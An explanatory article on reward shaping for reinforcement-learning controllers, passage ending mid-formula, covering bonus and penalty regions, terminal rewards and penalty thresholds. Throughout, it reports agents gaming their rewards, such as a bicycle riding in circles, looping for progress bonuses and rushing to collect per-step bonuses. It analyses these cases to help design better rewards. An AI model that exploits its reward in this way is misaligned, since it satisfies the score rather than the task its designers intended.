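# Bonus regions, penalty regions and terminal rewards in reinforcement learning for control

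## Rewards, returns and the ways of adding to them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise the total of a numerical score, the reward. Engineers use it to train controllers, such as those for the magnets that hold the plasma in a tokamak fusion device or for a cart that keeps a pendulum upright. The reward defines the task, but designers often also add reward for being in some states, subtract it in others, and add or subtract a large amount when an attempt ends. These adjustments can make learning much faster, but they can also change which behaviour is best, sometimes without the designer noticing.

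### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines by five elements: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function that gives a number for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each time step, the agent observes the state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, treats this as a requirement on how the designer describes the state. The requirement matters in practice for bonuses that the agent can receive only once.

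A policy is a rule for choosing actions: for each state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, each multiplied by a power of γ:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, each step of delay takes 1% off the worth of a reward. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step for ever. After the first payment, the same endless stream remains, one step later, so G = 1 + γG. Solving for G gives

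G = 1/(1 − γ) = 1/0.01 = 100.

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds as much to the return as a single immediate reward of 100. Half of that 100 comes from the first 69 steps and 99 of it from the first 459. Designers who think of a per-step bonus as small tend to forget this equivalence.

The value of a state, V, is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The Q-value, Q, is the expected return from taking a particular action in that state and following the policy afterwards. An optimal policy obtains the highest possible value from every state, and a process with finitely many states and actions always has at least one. Its values, marked with a star, satisfy two equations:

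Q\*(s, a) = E[R + γV\*(s′)]  and  V\*(s) = the largest Q\*(s, a) over the actions a.

Here s′ is the next state and E means the average over the possible next states and rewards. An agent that knew Q\* would not need to plan, because it could take the action with the highest Q\* value in its current state.

### A corridor with a pit and a goal

The example environment is a row of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. Cell 0 is a pit and cell 10 is the goal, and arriving in either ends the episode (one attempt from start to finish). In cells 1 to 9 the agent can go left, go right or stay, and the chosen move always succeeds. The discount factor is 0.99. The agent receives its reward on arrival, and staying counts as arriving in the same cell again. The base reward, which defines the task before anything is added, is 1 for arriving at the goal and 0 for every other move, including the fall into the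 pit. A designer will later add a bonus at cell 5.

The optimal policy is to go right from every cell. The goal is 10 − s moves from cell s, so V\*(s) = γ^(9−s), which gives 1 in cell 9, 0.961 in cell 5 and 0.923 in cell 1. In cell 5 the Q-values are 0.961 for right, 0.951 for staying and 0.941 for left. Each wasted step reduces the return by about 1%, solely because of discounting. With γ = 1, any policy that eventually reached the goal would be optimal. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets a version of this as an exercise: a robot gets a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The robot gets no better at escaping, because a slow escape earns the same return as a quick one.

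The base reward includes no penalty for falling into the pit, but an agent that steps left from cell 1 still loses the 0.923 it could have earned.

### How an episode stops

Reaching the pit or the goal is a termination, meaning that the task itself ends the episode. A time limit that stops the agent after, say, 200 steps produces a truncation. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) describe in *Gymnasium* how their widely used library of training environments separates the two, which its predecessor had not clearly done. Their example is a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the best strategy may be to cross the line in a way that would lead to a crash a moment later, because nothing after the finish affects the return. If it is a truncation, the agent should drive as though the race continued, which is safer but slower over those laps.

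Termination and truncation differ in one term of the learning update. Many algorithms move their estimate of a state's value towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. That next value is zero after a termination, but after a truncation the algorithm has to keep the estimate, because the agent could have continued collecting rewards. If a time limit stops the agent that earns 1 at every step, the target for its last step is 1 when the stop is treated as a termination and 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 when it is treated as a truncation.

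In a gridworld experiment, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found that an agent that made this mistake, treating time-outs as real endings, failed to learn the policy that is best without a time limit. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reported significant improvements from the corrected rule on simulated walking and running tasks, in particular on Ant and HalfCheetah, where episodes readily reach the 1,000-step limit. The rule is now built into tools such as *rl-triton* (2026), a set of fast graphics-processor routines for reinforcement learning, which uses a zero successor value at termination and a supplied continuation value at truncation.

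From here on, a terminal reward is a reward or penalty that the agent receives only on the transition that terminates the episode. Giving it at a truncation as well would make the reward depend on elapsed time, which the agent cannot observe unless the state includes it.

### Why designers of controllers add reward

Control problems usually specify a place the system must reach. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) formalises this as a goal set, a region that the system must eventually reach and then remain in, and points out that maximising return can conflict with reaching the region if the reward does not fit it. Giving a reward only at the goal looks like the safest way to make them fit, but it leaves the learner without guidance until it reaches the goal by chance. An agent that moves at random from cell 1 of the corridor reaches the goal before the pit in one episode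 out of ten, and the rest return 0. If the corridor extends 1,000 cells beyond the pit, the chance falls to one in a thousand.

Real benchmarks behave like the longer corridor. Mountain Car, in which a weak engine must rock a car out of a valley, is small and simple, but Towers and colleagues note that it is often difficult to solve without a deliberate exploration mechanism. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a grid world to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. On the 8×8 version, agents trained on the base reward alone succeeded in 2.3% of episodes. With added rewards that a language model wrote and then revised using the results of short training runs, agents succeeded in 97.6%. These agents could train for up to 50% more episodes, but control runs indicated that the extra training alone does not explain the gain.

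Designers are also tempted to penalise failure. A fall, a crash or a burnt-out motor is far worse for a machine's owner than a poor score, and a reward of 0 for failure leaves that harm out of the task. The can-collecting robot in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* receives 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. When the constraints are explicit, the reward tends to have more terms. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) lists four usual ones: a reward for meeting the terminal condition, a guidance reward that steers the agent towards it, a penalty for breaking a constraint on the state, and a running cost.

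An engineer who dislikes how a classical controller behaves adjusts its gains. With a learned controller, the engineer adjusts the reward instead, as *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) explains. The pendulum controller in *Technical Report on Reinforcement Learning Control on the Lucas-Nülle Inverted Pendulum* (2024) has a different reward formula for each region of states and actions. One formula pulls speed commands back into the range that the cart can manage. Another applies inside that range and serves the balancing task itself. Past a threshold angle, the reward also rises as the rotation slows.

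However, long-standing advice, given in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, is that the reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game. The chapter recommends putting such hints into the initial policy or the initial value estimates instead. That can work, but many designers already have a tuned reward function and want to know how adding another term will affect it.

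### When the added reward arrives

The timing of a shaping term, meaning any reward that a designer adds to the base reward, matters more at first than its size. For example, an agent starts in cell 4 of the corridor, steps into cell 5, stays there for two more steps and then walks right to the goal. The designer can attach a reward of 0.1 to cell 5 or to the end of the episode. The last column gives the discounted sum of the added rewards over the whole walk.

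| Time of payment | Rule in the corridor | Added return |
|---|---|---|
| Every step inside the region | 0.1 for each arrival in cell 5, staying included | 0.297 |
| Once, on entry | 0.1 for moving into cell 5 from another cell | 0.100 |
| Once, on exit | 0.1 for moving out of cell 5 | 0.097 |
| At the end of the episode | 0.1 on termination | 0.093 |
| As a difference of potentials | γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), with Φ = 0.1 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere | 0 |

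Penalties can be classified in the same way, with the sign reversed. A designer can also replace the base reward inside a region instead of adding to it. For example, *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines its penalty region by setting the reward to a fixed number on a chosen set of states.

"Once, on entry" can mean once per entry or once per episode. Under the rule in the table, an agent that shuttles between cells 4 and 5 enters cell 5 every second step and collects 0.1 each time. To give the bonus for the first entry only, the reward function needs a record of whether the agent has already entered the cell. Wang and colleagues gave theirs a record that lasts for the length of an episode. To satisfy the Markov condition, the state must then include a flag for whether the bonus has been collected, because the rewards still available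 from cell 5 depend on it. Without the flag, the agent cannot distinguish the two situations.

On most trajectories, a bonus for leaving a region is equivalent to a delayed bonus for entering it. They differ when an episode ends inside the region, because the agent would receive the entry bonus but not the exit bonus. A penalty on exit is useful in control because it discourages the agent from leaving a target region without rewarding it for staying there.

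Rewards at different times can also offset one another. *ELLA* (2021), a method that rewards an agent for completing subtasks described in language, gives the bonus for each subtask at most once per episode. It then subtracts the bonuses at the last step of a successful episode, scaled up to account for discounting over the delay. On the walk above, an entry bonus of 0.1 would require a deduction of 0.1/0.99⁷ ≈ 0.107 at the goal. The difference of potentials instead gives +0.099 on entry, −0.001 for each step that stays inside and −0.1 on exit, and the discounted sum of these rewards is exactly zero.

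Two rewards that look different can define the same task. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives two for balancing a pole on a cart: 1 for every step without a failure, or −1 at the failure and 0 otherwise. If failure ends the episode, both rewards are discounted with γ = 0.99, and the pole falls on step K, the per-step version returns 100 × (1 − γ^(K−1)) and the terminal version returns −γ^(K−1). The first return is 100 plus 100 times the second, so the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

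### Two separate questions

Whether the added reward changes the optimal policy depends only on the decision process and the reward, so a designer can in principle work it out without a learner. When cell 5 gives its bonus at every step, the walk above, with its two idle steps, returns 0.932 + 0.297 = 1.229 including the base reward. Walking straight through returns 0.951 + 0.1 = 1.051, so two idle steps are better than none. Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the example of a soccer agent that earns reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. *ELLA* cites a simulated bicycle that learned to circle its goal.

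The literature does not use the word "shaping" consistently. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) introduces it as a change that improves learning without altering the optimal policy. Murphy uses it for any added function, which in general can alter the optimal policy. The wider meaning is safer, since many terms called shaping come with no guarantee. For example, the main theorem in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* recovers the optimal policy of the original problem only when the weight on the guidance reward is zero.

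The other question is what a learner finds in practice. This depends on the algorithm, how it explores and the training budget. An added reward can leave the optimal policy unchanged and still misdirect a learner for longer than the budget allows. It can also create a new, unwanted optimum that a particular learner never discovers. On a small grid task that combines navigation with avoiding lava, Wang and colleagues measured 64.4% success with no added reward, 63.1% with rewards that people had written and tuned, and 38.2% with rewards from a single request to a language model. Results varied widely between the ten training runs of each kind. A drop like the last one could mean that the reward changed the best policy or that training stopped before the agent learned the right one, and the success rate alone is not enough to tell which.

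## What a bonus region does to the best policy

A bonus region is a set of states where the agent receives extra positive reward, either on entry or while it is inside. Designers usually want the agent to collect the bonus in passing and then finish the task. But if the bonus arrives at every step, the agent gives up future bonuses by leaving, and the goal reward has to be large enough to make up for them.

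### Staying or finishing

Suppose that cell 5 of the corridor gives b = 1 for every arrival, staying included, and that the goal gives G instead of 1. An agent that stays in cell 5 for ever collects

b/(1 − γ) = 1/0.01 = 100.

An agent that walks right from cell 5 reaches the goal on its fifth move, so its return is γ⁴G, or 0.961G. Leaving is better only if

G > 100/0.99⁴ ≈ 104.1.

An agent that stays for n steps and then leaves gets a return of 100 × (1 − γⁿ) + 0.961G × γⁿ. This is a weighted average of the two returns above, so it is never higher than the larger of them. As the bonus grows, the best policy therefore switches directly from leaving at once to never leaving.

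Akimov (2019), in *Distributed Soft Actor-Critic with Multivariate Reward Representation and Knowledge Distillation*, describes something similar in a simulated walking competition. When a bonus for bending the knees had a large weight, agents got stuck with their knees bent, and when it had a small weight, they ignored the bonus. Akimov dropped the bonus and gives no measurements, so this is an anecdote, but it is consistent with the arithmetic.

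The best policy also depends on where the agent starts. With G = 100, an agent in cell 8 heads for the goal, which is two moves away, because that returns 99 and going back to cell 5 returns 98.01. In cell 7 the goal is three moves away, and the agent turns back because cell 5 now gives the return of 99 and the goal gives 98.01.

With the corridor's original goal reward of 1, any per-step bonus above 0.961 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0096 keeps the agent in cell 5. The bonus of 0.1 used earlier is about ten times larger, so even an agent in cell 9, one move from the goal, would do better to turn back.

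The threshold also depends on the discount factor, even if the rewards stay the same. At γ = 0.999, staying forever is worth 1,000, so the goal reward must exceed 1,000/0.999⁴ ≈ 1,004. With a goal reward of 200, the agent finishes at γ = 0.99, because finishing is worth 192 and staying is worth 100. If the designer raises γ to 0.999 to make the agent more far-sighted, finishing is worth 199 and staying is worth 1,000, so the agent stays in the bonus region. Without discounting, no finite goal reward is large enough to make the agent finish.

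In *Reward function and initial values*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat study a task in which every move gives the same reward r, except the move that reaches the goal. They show that the goal must give more than r/(1 − γ). If it gives less, the best policy is to wander at random and avoid only the goal. The distance to the goal does not affect this limit because the agent keeps receiving r on the way. In the corridor, the factor γ⁴ appears because an agent that leaves cell 5 goes without the bonus for four steps before the goal reward arrives.

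The same paper tests a bonus region around the goal. A simulated mouse searches a maze of 20 × 20 cells for cheese, with γ = 0.9, and receives a reward of 10 × exp(−d²/2σ²) at each step, where d is its distance from the cheese. With σ = 2, the region reaches about six steps from the goal, and the mouse learned faster. With σ = 3.5, the region reaches about ten steps and includes dead ends. Performance got worse from about the 80th trial because the reward drew the mouse into these dead ends, which it could leave only by a run of random moves.

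By the threshold rule, even the smaller region looks dangerous. If we ignore the noise in its movements, a mouse that hovered one step from the cheese would collect 8.8 per step, worth 88 in all, against a single 10 for reaching the cheese. The mouse still finished, possibly because of how the program handled the last step. The paper's update rule has no special case for that step, and Matignon and colleagues set all initial value estimates to 100. If the program kept that estimate for the goal cell, reaching the cheese would count as 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100. In that case, the same reward could fail in software that correctly uses a value of zero after termination.

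These problems don't arise when the system is supposed to stay in the region. In the paper's other experiment, a motor swings a pendulum upwards, and one of the rewards is 1 whenever the pendulum is within 45 degrees of upright. The task has no goal outside that region that the bonus could conflict with.

### Loops that pay

An agent can collect a bonus repeatedly by staying still, which is simplest, or by going round a loop of states. If the rewards on one lap of L steps have a discounted sum of S, repeating the lap for ever gives a return of S/(1 − γᴸ). This formula also covers staying in cell 5, which is a lap of one step.

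Bonuses for progress often create such loops. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a small example with four positions in a row and a goal at the right-hand end. Each move between positions gives −1, the move into the goal gives +100, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every move to the right between positions, so that move now gives +2, while a move to the left still gives −1.

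Walking straight from the leftmost position to the goal returns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. But a step right followed by a step left returns +1 and puts the agent back where it began. After 107 such pairs, the agent has collected more than the direct walk returns, and it can continue forever.

Discounting can hide the fault. At γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever from the leftmost position gives a return of (2 − 0.99)/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 51, while the direct walk gives about 103. At γ = 0.999, the returns are about 501 and 106. The loop becomes the better choice once γ exceeds roughly 0.995, so a designer could test this reward at a lower discount factor, find nothing wrong, and later get the looping policy at a higher one.

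The problem arises because moving left carries no penalty to match the bonus for moving right. If each move left also subtracts 3, a step right and a step left together return 2 − 4 = −2, the same as before the designer added the bonus. The added rewards then total 9 on every route from the leftmost position to the goal, however often the agent turns back. This is an example of potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that such shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

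### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known case of a loop that yields reward comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). The agent had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. *The Essential Dynamics Algorithm* (Martin, 2004) describes the same task in more detail. The goal is 1 km away. The agent controls the torque on the handlebars and how far the rider leans to one side, and random noise disturbs the rider's position. If the bicycle tilts by more than 12 degrees, it falls and the attempt ends.

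In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode the bicycle in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they note that "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". *ELLA* describes circles around the goal instead, which does not match this account.

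A simplified reward shows why circling can earn more than riding to the goal. Suppose the agent receives 1 for each metre it gets closer to a goal 1,000 metres away and 0 when it moves away. A lap of a circle with a radius of 20 metres is 126 metres long and brings the bicycle about 40 metres closer before taking it back, so the lap earns about 40. A lap with a radius of 50 metres earns about 100 over 314 metres. Both earn roughly a third of a point per metre. Riding straight to the goal earns a full point per metre but stops at 1,000 points, and a bicycle that keeps circling passes that total after a little over 3 km.

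With discounting, however, circling at the start would not be the best policy under this simplified reward. The agent would do better to ride towards the goal first, which earns reward at a higher rate, and circle only near the end. The circles around the starting point may therefore reflect a learner that settled on a suboptimal policy it had found early, as well as a reward that encouraged the wrong behaviour.

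Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that Randløv and Alstrøm tuned the shaping function by hand to trade balance against direction. The need for this tuning led Laud to study ways of learning the shaping function instead. Martin, citing a 2000 paper by Randløv, reports that the bicycle took 1,700 attempts to ride stably and 4,200 to first reach the goal. Hand tuning does not seem to have removed the circles completely, since the resulting policies still tended to circle while drifting towards the goal and rode about 7 km to cover 1 km.

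The physics of the bicycle did not require this. Martin drew 100,000 simple policies at random, and 0.55% of them reached the goal in all 30 test rides, with a median distance of 1,009 metres. Martin's own algorithm used a cost equal to the square of the angle between the bicycle's heading and the goal, plus ten times the square of the tilt. The heading term averages about 3.3 for riding in a circle and 0 for riding straight at the goal. The bicycle fell 40 to 60 times before it rode stably, and soon afterwards it went directly to the goal. Both the algorithm and the reward were different, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from each.

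### Charging for the way back

The one-sided progress bonus is still in use. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trains a simulated robot arm to reach a point among pillars. Its progress term is λ × max(0, reduction in distance), where λ is a weight, so the term adds no penalty when the distance grows. According to the paper, this is because the arm sometimes has to move away from the goal to get around a pillar.

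Two other parts of the reward discourage loops. Each step subtracts the arm's current distance from the goal, and the episode ends with a one-time success bonus once the arm is within 3 cm. A loop therefore increases the total reward only if λ is large enough. If an arm moves back and forth between 3 cm and 6 cm from the goal, each lap subtracts 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.09 and adds 0.03λ, so with no discounting the lap increases the total reward if λ is above 3. A designer can do this calculation for the longest stroke the arm can make in one step.

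A symmetric progress term would also allow detours. An arm that moves 10 cm away and then 10 cm back loses and regains the same amount of reward, apart from a small effect of discounting. The penalty for moving away makes learning harder, because the first step of the detour looks worse to an agent that has not yet learned what follows, but it does not change the best policy.

*Into My Arms* (2026), on robots that carry objects and people, first gave the robot a bonus at every time step for placing the object precisely. The agent rushed to the goal so that it could collect the bonus for longer, and it placed the object less precisely. A per-step bonus can therefore also produce haste. The paper replaced it with a symmetric reward, the change in the precision score since the previous step. Over an episode these changes add up to the net improvement, whatever the route.

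The robot also gets a reward for returning to its resting posture, but only while the object is at its goal. Without that condition, the robot could push the object aside as it withdrew and still collect the reward. The remaining two rewards are one-time bonuses, one for placing the object and one for returning to rest with the object still in place.

### Paying once

The table compares the remedies in the corridor, with γ = 0.99, when the agent has just arrived in cell 5 and received a bonus of 1. The middle column gives the further shaping reward the agent could collect by never finishing. The last column gives the goal reward above which it leaves for the goal at once.

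| Rule | Further reward without finishing | Leaves at once if G is above |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus at every step | 100 | 104.1 |
| Bonus at every step, at most ten more times | 9.6 | 104.1 |
| Bonus at every entry | 49.7 | 51.8 |
| Bonus at every entry, charge of 1 at every exit | 0 | 1.04 |
| Bonus at first entry, subtracted again at the goal | 0 | 1.05 |
| Bonus at first entry only | 0 | 0 |
| Difference of potentials, with Φ = 1 in cell 5 | −1 | 0 |

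A cap on the number of bonuses does not change the threshold, but it limits how long the agent delays going to the goal. With a cap of ten and G below 104.1, the agent collects all ten bonuses and then goes to the goal. Giving the bonus at every entry merely halves the total bonus, because the agent can still leave and re-enter the region repeatedly.

The exit penalty removes nearly all of the problem, but an agent can still avoid it by never leaving the cell. With the original goal reward of 1, the agent would stay, because leaving incurs an immediate penalty of 1 and brings a discounted goal reward of only 0.961. The difference of potentials removes this incentive to stay by subtracting 0.01 from the reward for each step spent in the cell.

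Giving the bonus only on the first entry removes the agent's reason to stay or return, but it can still make a detour worthwhile. Suppose a side passage of five cells branches off the corridor at cell 9, with a one-time bonus of 10 at its far end, and the goal reward is 100. Going straight to the goal from cell 9 returns 100. Visiting the end of the passage first delays the goal by ten steps, which reduces the discounted goal reward to 90.44. The bonus arrives on the fifth move, with a discounted value of 9.61. The detour therefore returns 100.04 and is narrowly the best policy.

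A higher discount factor reduces the loss from delay, so a smaller bonus can make the same detour optimal. At γ = 0.999, ten steps of delay reduce the discounted goal reward by only 1%, and a bonus of 1 is enough.

To follow this policy, the agent needs a flag that records whether it has collected the bonus, because it has to walk out through the passage and then back through the same cells. The flag splits each cell into two states, so the agent can move in one direction before collecting the bonus and in the other afterwards. Without the flag, a fixed rule that looks only at the current cell either ignores the bonus or takes the agent to the end of the passage and never brings it back.

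Each one-time bonus needs its own flag, so every added bonus doubles the number of flag combinations. The *ELLA* experiments include a task with 36 possible subtasks, each with its own one-time bonus, which gives about 69 billion combinations, too many to store in a table. *ELLA* uses a recurrent neural network because the agent sees only part of its surroundings. The network reads the whole sequence of observations, so it can in principle also remember what the agent has already done.

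Subtracting the bonus at the goal, as *ELLA* does, removes the profit from the detour, which then returns only 90.44. *ELLA* deliberately leaves the bonuses in place when an episode fails, because subtracting them there too would cancel the guidance that an agent needs before its first success. An agent that fails on purpose could then keep them. To prevent this, *ELLA* limits the size of each bonus λ:

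λ < γᴴ × r_H / N,

where H is the maximum length of an episode, r_H is the reward for succeeding at the last possible moment and N is the number of subtasks. All the bonuses together are then worth less than the slowest success. In the task with 36 subtasks, H is 128 and r_H is 2, so with γ = 0.99 the limit is about 0.015. An immediate success in the same task gives 20.

Bonuses that small may not guide the agent much. *ELLA* therefore loosens the limit when the designer knows that good solutions take far fewer steps than H, or that fewer subtasks can occur in one episode. It reports that the larger bonuses can speed up learning, but the guarantee then depends on the designer's estimate being right.

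### What experiments show about size

Recent experiments on the size of a bonus mostly concern bonuses for completing a task, where the main risk is making the bonus too small. *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (2025) trains simulated people with muscles and joints to use interfaces. Every model trained without a completion bonus failed. In a task that involved pressing whichever button was indicated, the model needed both the bonus and a reward based on its distance from the button.

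With some versions of that distance reward, the agent rested its hand on the previous button and did not move to the new one. The paper suggests that the version that worked gave the agent just enough incentive to move. The reward also penalized muscular effort, so the agent had a reason to rest instead of finishing, even though the old button carried no bonus.

*Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) varied the weight of the bonus in the button task from 0 to 100. Lower weights gave lower success rates. Without an effort penalty, even the largest weights did not reduce success, though they could slow learning. This fits the threshold rule, since a larger reward for finishing only makes finishing more attractive. Increasing a bonus for being somewhere on the way to the goal, by contrast, pushes the best policy away from finishing.

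Whether a reward is large depends on the scale of the other rewards. *Text2Touch* (2025), which trains a robot hand to turn objects by touch, found that a fixed success bonus could hinder learning when a language model wrote the rest of the reward, because the scale of those rewards varied widely. The paper addressed this by letting the language model scale the bonus along with the other rewards. In the corridor, the goal reward must be more than 104 times the per-step bonus at γ = 0.99, whatever units the designer uses.

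## What a penalty region does, and how large a penalty must be

A penalty region is a set of states where the designer subtracts reward, either on entry or at every step inside. If the agent can pass through the region and carry on, it does so whenever the shortcut gains more discounted reward than the penalty subtracts. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100 and the direct route takes five moves, the first three of which land in penalised cells. A detour around those cells takes 15 moves. With γ = 0.99, the discounted goal reward is 96.1 by the direct route and 86.9 by the detour, so the agent takes the detour only if the penalty is more than about 3.1 per cell.

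A collision or a fall is different, because the designer usually wants to rule it out altogether. The penalty must then outweigh everything the agent could gain on the way to failing, and the agent may become unable to avoid failure long before it happens.

### States from which failure is certain

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car approaching a pedestrian. Once the car is too close and too fast, no action can prevent a collision, but a penalty for collisions does not apply until the car hits the pedestrian. To be useful, the penalty must also lower the value of these earlier states, so that the agent brakes while braking can still prevent the collision.

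The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure forever. From any state outside it, every sequence of actions ends in failure. In the corridor, where falling into the pit is the only failure, cells 1 to 9 belong to the kernel because the agent can always turn back. Suppose cells 1 to 3 are a slippery slope, where the agent slides one cell left at each step whatever it does. The kernel then starts at cell 4.

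With a penalty p for arriving in the pit and no other rewards on the slope, the value is −p in cell 1, −0.99p in cell 2 and −0.98p in cell 3. The designer does not need to know where the slope begins, because the penalty lowers the value of every cell on it.

However, discounting shrinks the penalty before the agent reaches it, and the agent may collect rewards on the slope. Suppose that a badly placed bonus gives 1 for each arrival on the slope. Stepping left from cell 4 then returns 2.97 − 0.97p, and walking right to the goal returns 0.951, so the penalty must exceed 2.08. At γ = 0.5, the bonuses on the slope are worth only 1.75, but the penalty is discounted to an eighth of its size, so the threshold rises to 13.75.

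### A finite penalty that is large enough

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Safe Value Functions*. They assume that the dynamics are deterministic, that rewards are bounded, and that an agent outside the viability kernel fails within some maximum time T. Under these assumptions, there is a finite threshold p\* such that, for any penalty above p\*, every optimal controller that starts inside the kernel never fails and obtains the highest return possible for a safe controller.

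This property also holds for penalties far above the threshold. A safe controller never incurs the penalty, so its return is the same whether the penalty is 100 or 100,000, and the ranking of safe controllers does not change.

The threshold comes from comparing the best case for leaving the kernel with the worst case for staying. An agent that leaves gets at most R_leave for that action, then at most R_out per step until it fails and loses p. An agent that stays gets at least R_stay, then at least V_min. Leaving is worse if

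R_leave + γ × [R_out × (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) − γ^T × p] < R_stay + γ × V_min.

Solving for p gives the discrete-time threshold:

p\* = [R_out × (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_min] / γ^T.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| T | The longest that failure can take from a state outside the kernel | 50 steps |
| R_out | The largest reward for a step outside the kernel | 1 |
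| R_leave | The largest reward for any action that leaves the kernel or starts outside it | 1 |
| R_stay | The smallest reward for an action that stays in the kernel | 0 |
| V_min | The lowest value of any state in the kernel under the best safe controller | 0 |

In this example, the agent can earn up to 1 per step on its way to failure, and the worst safe state offers no reward. The next table gives the threshold for four discount factors. The second column is the most the agent can gain by leaving, before subtracting the penalty. The third is γ^51, the weight of the penalty when the agent decides. The threshold is the second column divided by the third.

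| γ | Gain from leaving | Weight of the penalty | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 50.7 | 95% | 53 |
| 0.99 | 40.7 | 60% | 68 |
| 0.95 | 18.6 | 7.3% | 255 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 0.46% | 2,147 |

A short-sighted agent needs a larger penalty to deter it from failing. It discounts both the rewards on the way to failure and the penalty, but the penalty loses far more of its weight because it comes at the end, while the rewards start at once. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the gain from failing to a quarter but raises the penalty threshold by a factor of about 32.

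Thomas and colleagues independently derived a similar threshold. In their version, the agent stays in the failure state and loses C at every step from then on. C must exceed (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max, where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards and H is the maximum number of steps to failure. Dividing C by 1 − γ gives the equivalent single penalty, which for the same numbers is about 65 at γ = 0.99 and about 1,930 at γ = 0.9. These figures differ slightly from the earlier ones because the two proofs count steps differently. Their algorithm recomputes C during training from the rewards seen so far, so the designer only has to supply H.

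Since the threshold grows exponentially with T, the designer can reduce it by penalising an earlier sign of failure. If every trajectory that is bound to fail reaches some recognisable state within 25 steps, and the designer ends the episode there with the penalty, the threshold at γ = 0.9 falls from 2,147 to 146. For a walking robot, that state might be a tilt from which it cannot recover.

Raising the discount factor can also increase the penalty required, as another example in *Safe Value Functions* shows. A robot on a shelf loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 point per second while it falls off the near end, after which it breaks. Crossing the shelf takes five seconds and falling takes one. The example uses continuous time, with a time constant τ that corresponds to γ = e^(−1/τ) per second. The penalty must exceed 59 for τ = 0.2, but only 4.3 for τ = 2.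 For τ = 100 the threshold rises to 5.9, because the points lost by crossing are barely discounted. Without discounting it would be 6, the five points lost by crossing plus the one gained by falling.

The formula gives a sufficient penalty, which may be larger than the smallest one that works. Designers seldom know all its terms, because V_min and T depend on a kernel that they usually cannot compute. The assumption about T also fails in many smooth models of balance, where the time to fall grows without limit as the starting state approaches the edge of the kernel. Massiani and colleagues reply that such models are inaccurate near the edge and that real robots fall within a bounded time.

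### Rewards that raise the threshold

The formula also shows how task rewards can make failure harder to prevent. *Safe Value Functions* illustrates this with a simplified satellite that has a weak thruster and moves towards or away from a planet. Its task is to reach the point where the forces on it balance, and it fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. The discount factor is 0.6 per one-second step, so a penalty ten seconds away keeps only 0.6% of its weight.

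The simplest reward gives 1 at the balance point and 0 everywhere else. The satellite can reach that point from every state in the kernel but from no state outside it, so any penalty above zero is enough.

To give more frequent feedback, a designer might give a reward of 1 whenever the satellite is within one unit of the right distance, whatever its speed. Some satellites that receive this reward are moving too fast to avoid failure. The penalty must now reach 111 for the value function to be safe everywhere. At γ = 0.6, even a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth only 2.5, so most of the 111 is needed because the penalty is discounted over the steps before failure.

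In a third version, the designer subtracts 1 whenever the satellite moves fast, and also subtracts the square of the thrust. Some states inside the kernel then have very low values, because the satellite must lose a lot of reward to avoid failure. The required penalty is 136. Losses at every safe step can also give an agent a reason to end the episode early, which the next section covers.

Positive rewards inside the kernel and negative rewards outside it never raise the threshold. A designer rarely knows the kernel exactly, but may know some states that are certainly inside it and can give bonuses only in those states. For the satellite, this would mean adding a speed limit to the condition for the bonus.

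### Chance and tolerated risk

The theorem covers systems in which a controller can avoid failure with certainty. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, studied undiscounted tasks in which chance affects the outcome and some risk may be unavoidable. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of failure as small as possible, and they give a penalty that guarantees this whatever the other rewards are:

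penalty > (R_max − R_min) × D/C.

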